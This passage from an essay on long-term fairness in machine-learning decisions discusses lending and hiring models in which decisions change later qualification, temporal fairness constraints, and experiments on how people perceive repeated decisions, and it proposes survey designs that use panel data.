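The bank gains because it can lend again to those who repaid and refuse those who defaulted. Borrowers don't necessarily gain, because a loan still lowers the expected score of anyone whose chance of repaying is below two thirds. The unfairness measure counts refusals, so it can improve while scores fall. The result also depends on how fairness is defined. When unfairness was the gap between the two refusal rates, which amounts to demographic parity, the bank did best by ignoring the gap. Narrowing it also meant refusing more white applicants, who were the large majority.

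Valdrighi and colleagues found that accuracy can mislead banks that use it to judge their own performance. In an extreme test where scores could only fall, the bank's accuracy improved as Black applicants became less creditworthy, because refusing them was correct more often.

They also assumed that a refusal costs the applicant 50 points, whereas Liu and colleagues treated refusals as harmless. This assumption can change which policy is better for a group. In the example above, demographic parity with 80% approvals would now be better for B than the profit-only policy, because B's average would fall by 22 points instead of 29.5. A refused credit application lowers a real score only slightly, but a year without work may hurt a job applicant much more, so the same fairness notion could do harm in lending and good in hiring.

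Liu and colleagues looked only one step ahead. In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues extended the lending model to many steps in *Fairness Is Not Static*, which also covers college admissions and the allocation of attention. *ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020) describes one of their findings, that a bank can satisfy equal opportunity at every step and still violate it over the whole run. Suppose there are two groups, A and B, and in each group the bank approves 50% of the applicants who would repay in the first year and 80% in the second. If A has 50 such applicants each year, the bank approves 65 of the 100 over the two years. If B has 80 in the first year and 20 in the second, the bank approves 56 of the 100. A single figure for the two years would therefore show a gap between the groups, even though their approval rates were equal in each year.

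### A leg-up or a loss of motivation

In the lending model, the only thing that changes is the score. Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, allow people to respond to a decision in whatever way they do in life, by training, giving up or copying others. Their model is partially observed, because the firm sees an applicant's file but not whether he or she is qualified. Four probabilities describe each group's response:

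T(y, d) = P(qualified next time | qualification now = y, decision = d)

Acceptance can give people experience or money that makes them more likely to be qualified next time. It can also reduce their motivation, while those who were refused work harder. How a fairness notion affects people depends on which of these effects is stronger.

Suppose the firm that hires 50 people from group A and 30 from group B offers one-year contracts. To reach demographic parity, it hires 20 more people from B, all unqualified. If an unqualified person has a 50% chance of becoming qualified after being hired and a 20% chance after being rejected, B will have six more qualified applicants next year than it would have had without the extra hires. If these chances are reversed, B will have six fewer.

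Zhang and colleagues prove a long-run version of this for a firm that maximises its immediate reward at each step. They assume that the process settles at a single end point and that the groups differ only in how they respond to decisions. Demographic parity and equal opportunity then never widen the final gap in qualifications if the leg-up is stronger than the loss of motivation for everyone, and never narrow it if the loss of motivation is stronger. They also show that if the groups would end up equally qualified without any constraint, but equally qualified people from the two groups have different-looking files, imposing either notion makes the groups end up unequally qualified.

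The paper's tests start from real credit and criminal justice data and simulate everything afterwards. In the credit simulations, where the leg-up was stronger, demographic parity generally brought the groups closer together than equal opportunity did. In some of the criminal justice simulations, reoffending rates swung back and forth without settling.

Some real-world evidence suggests that a favorable decision can help people become better qualified. Zhang and colleagues cite research on group lending in which training and leadership among borrowers improved repayment. In hiring, Bohren and colleagues found that an early callback gap kept Black applicants from gaining experience. Neither source provides all four of the model's probabilities, and an employer can also change them. Raising any of the four increases the long-run share of qualified people in the model, so a firm that worries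 about lost motivation can combine its fairness notion with training for the people it hires.

Later papers have built on the model more than they have tested its assumptions. *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints* (2022) replaces the short-sighted firm with one that values future rewards. The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) confirms the general warning that off-the-shelf fairness methods may not achieve fairness over time.

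### Parity now, parity later or the best path

When decisions have lasting effects, a fairness requirement must specify when people should be treated or end up equal. *Achieving Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Decision Making* (Hu and Zhang, 2022) places two kinds of constraint on a system. One limits the influence of race or sex on each decision at the time it is made, which the law may require. The other limits the influence that remains at a chosen future date because of earlier decisions. Hu and Zhang note that the two can conflict, since removing an old disadvantage may require decisions that look unequal today.

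Reinforcement learning tends to favour long-term outcomes, and *Designing Long term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* criticises such methods for usually sacrificing short-term fairness and neglecting the needs of the people affected now.

Another possible aim is equal progress. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) proposes "qualification gain parity", which requires the average gain in qualification over time to be the same for each group. The drawback is that equal gains don't narrow the gap between groups that start far apart. If 50% of group A and 30% of group B are qualified at first, and both gain ten percentage points, the condition is met but the gap is still 20 points.

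Liu and colleagues suggest dropping parity and maximising the disadvantaged group's average score, while limiting how much profit the bank gives up. In the example, the bank would approve 40% of B and 80% of A. A supporter of equal rates would object, even though no other policy gives B a higher average score.

We can't learn from most fairness surveys which of these aims people share. In the 2019 experiment on crime and cancer predictions, a participant who preferred equal rates may have wanted them for their own sake or expected them to bring the groups together over time. The experiment presented single decisions with no later consequences, so participants with either motive would have given the same answers.

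### Experiments with repeated decisions

Two studies from 2024 come closer. In *Dynamic Fairness Perceptions in Human-Robot Interaction*, Claure, Candon and colleagues (2024) had 40 people play a version of Space Invaders against one robot while a second robot, Nao, helped both players. In the first two-minute game, Nao divided its help equally. In the next two games, it favoured one side during either the first or the second half. That side was always the participant for some people and always the competitor for the rest. Participants later watched a video of their games and marked how fair Nao seemed at each moment.

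Participants' judgments of fairness changed during the games and depended on when the unequal help came. A single rating at the end would not have captured this. The study is small, and losing a game to a robot has little in common with losing a job, but its method would transfer easily to other settings. Claure and colleagues also tested what predicts a judgment of unfairness at a given moment. Two factors, the sense of being worse off and the sense of a moral wrong, predicted it better than the same two combined with a third, whether the robot could have acted differently.

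Gemalmaz and Yin (2024), in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models*, ran three experiments in which people could respond to decisions about themselves. The experiments had 368, 713 and 416 participants, who each played a small business owner applying to a bank whose AI model made the decisions. Participants started with 600 coins. Each application cost 50 coins, and an approval paid 100. After the first application, they could stop, apply again, or first spend 5 coins trying to raise their credit score, for up to nine more rounds.

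In the first experiment, each attempt to improve had a 44% chance of success. The fair model approved 15% of applications at the lowest credit level and seven percentage points more at each level above it. The unfair model's approval rate was 20 percentage points higher for "red" applicants than for "blue" ones at every level. Participants saw how both groups fared after each round. The second experiment made improvement harder or easier for people with low scores, and the third replaced the colours with the participants' own gender.

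Bias did not change how willing people were to improve or keep applying in any of the experiments. But they considered the model less fair when it was biased against their own group, especially when improvement was harder for people with low scores. A bank that judges its fairness by whether customers return could therefore miss that they consider it unfair.

The finding about self-improvement is less surprising given that the bias in the first experiment was the same at every credit level. Moving up a level was worth as much to blue applicants as to red ones, so a player trying only to maximize coins would have ignored the bias. In real life, a biased employer may also give less weight to better qualifications from applicants in the disfavored group, as Bertrand and Mullainathan found with résumés. Applicants who noticed this would have less reason to improve.

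An earlier experiment by Gemalmaz and Yin (2022) did find that people's willingness to stay depended on whether the system favoured their group. Participants could leave but could not improve, which may explain the difference. This difference matters for simulations such as *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, in which loan applicants can opt out, because their results depend on what makes people leave.

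### How long the past should count

Systems that divide goods repeatedly also need a rule about old allocations. FAReL's sliding window drops them after a set time. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, let them fade gradually. The system keeps a running total Z for each person and updates it in every round, where u is the latest benefit:

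new Z = γₚ × old Z + u

At γₚ = 0 only the current round counts, and at γₚ = 1 all past rounds count in full. In one of their examples, Alice takes part alone for ten rounds before Bob joins. Suppose the system has one unit to give away each round and always gives it to the person with the lower total. At γₚ = 1, Bob gets the next ten units in a row. At γₚ = 0.9 he gets five before Alice receives another, and at γₚ = 0.5 he gets one.

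Kumar and Yeoh argue for discounting mainly on practical grounds, because a system with full memory has to distinguish more and more possible totals over time. After 1,000 rounds with up to one unit each, a person's total can be anything up to 1,000, whereas with γₚ = 0.9 it can never exceed 10. They prove this limit and report that a learning system found fair policies with discounting but failed with full memory as the number of rounds grew.

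Kumar and Yeoh also appeal to psychological research showing that people give less weight to distant events and forgive old wrongs more easily. This research supports some discounting, but a designer can't use it to choose between a γₚ of 0.5 and one of 0.99. It is also a weak reason to forget harm that is still having effects. A taxi driver who had a bad week last year has probably recovered, but someone a college wrongly rejected still lacks the degree. They acknowledge that full memory suits areas such as long-term health care and education funding, where past disparities matter.

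### Asking about trajectories

A more useful survey would show people how each policy is likely to develop. For a lender, it might offer these plans, with invented figures:

| Plan | Approvals now (A, B) | Approvals in year ten (A, B) | B's average score in year ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal now | 60%, 60% | 65%, 45% | 560 |
| Equal later | 70%, 40% | 60%, 60% | 610 |
| Best for B | 75%, 45% | 80%, 65% | 630 |

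The third plan is better for B than the second on every figure shown, so someone who still prefers the second values equality itself. Someone who chooses the first puts today's applicants ahead of later ones, or perhaps distrusts ten-year forecasts. Researchers could separate these motives by telling some respondents that the forecasts are reliable and others that they are rough guesses. They should also vary the cause of the original gap and tell respondents whether the people refused now are the ones who will benefit later.

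The survey could also measure γₚ. Respondents would hear about Alice and Bob and say how many units Bob should get before Alice receives another. An answer of five corresponds to a γₚ of about 0.9. Some respondents should hear that Bob chose to join late and others that the organisers had kept him out, since people may want a longer memory if he was kept out.

Respondents could then play through a shortened version of their preferred plan and rate it after every round, as in the robot study. Some would be refused throughout the early rounds. If many of them changed their minds, a bank should be wary of relying on the opinions of people who had only read about the plan.

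The forecasts need data on how people respond to decisions. Sociologists and economists have collected such data for decades in panel studies, which interview the same people repeatedly. The Panel Study of Income Dynamics has followed American families since 1968, and the National Longitudinal Surveys began following a large group of young Americans in 1979. These studies are valuable because they keep following people after an employer turns them down, but they record the jobs people held much better than their failed applications.

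The Federal Reserve Bank of New York has a panel of credit records that goes back to 1999 and is updated every quarter. It doesn't include race, and researchers usually have to infer a refusal when an enquiry isn't followed by a new account. American mortgage records include race and the lender's decision, but not what happens to the applicant afterwards. To estimate T(y, d) for each group, researchers would probably have to link several sources.

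They would also need a fair comparison. Accepted applicants usually differ from refused ones before the decision, so acceptance alone doesn't explain a later gap between them. Comparing people just above and just below a lender's cut-off reduces this problem, as does comparing strict and lenient screeners, which Li and colleagues did. Both methods measure how borderline applicants respond, and these applicants are the first to be affected when a bank adopts a new fairness notion. The methods are much less informative about a change as large as the one from 20% to 80% approvals, which would reach people far below the old cut-off.
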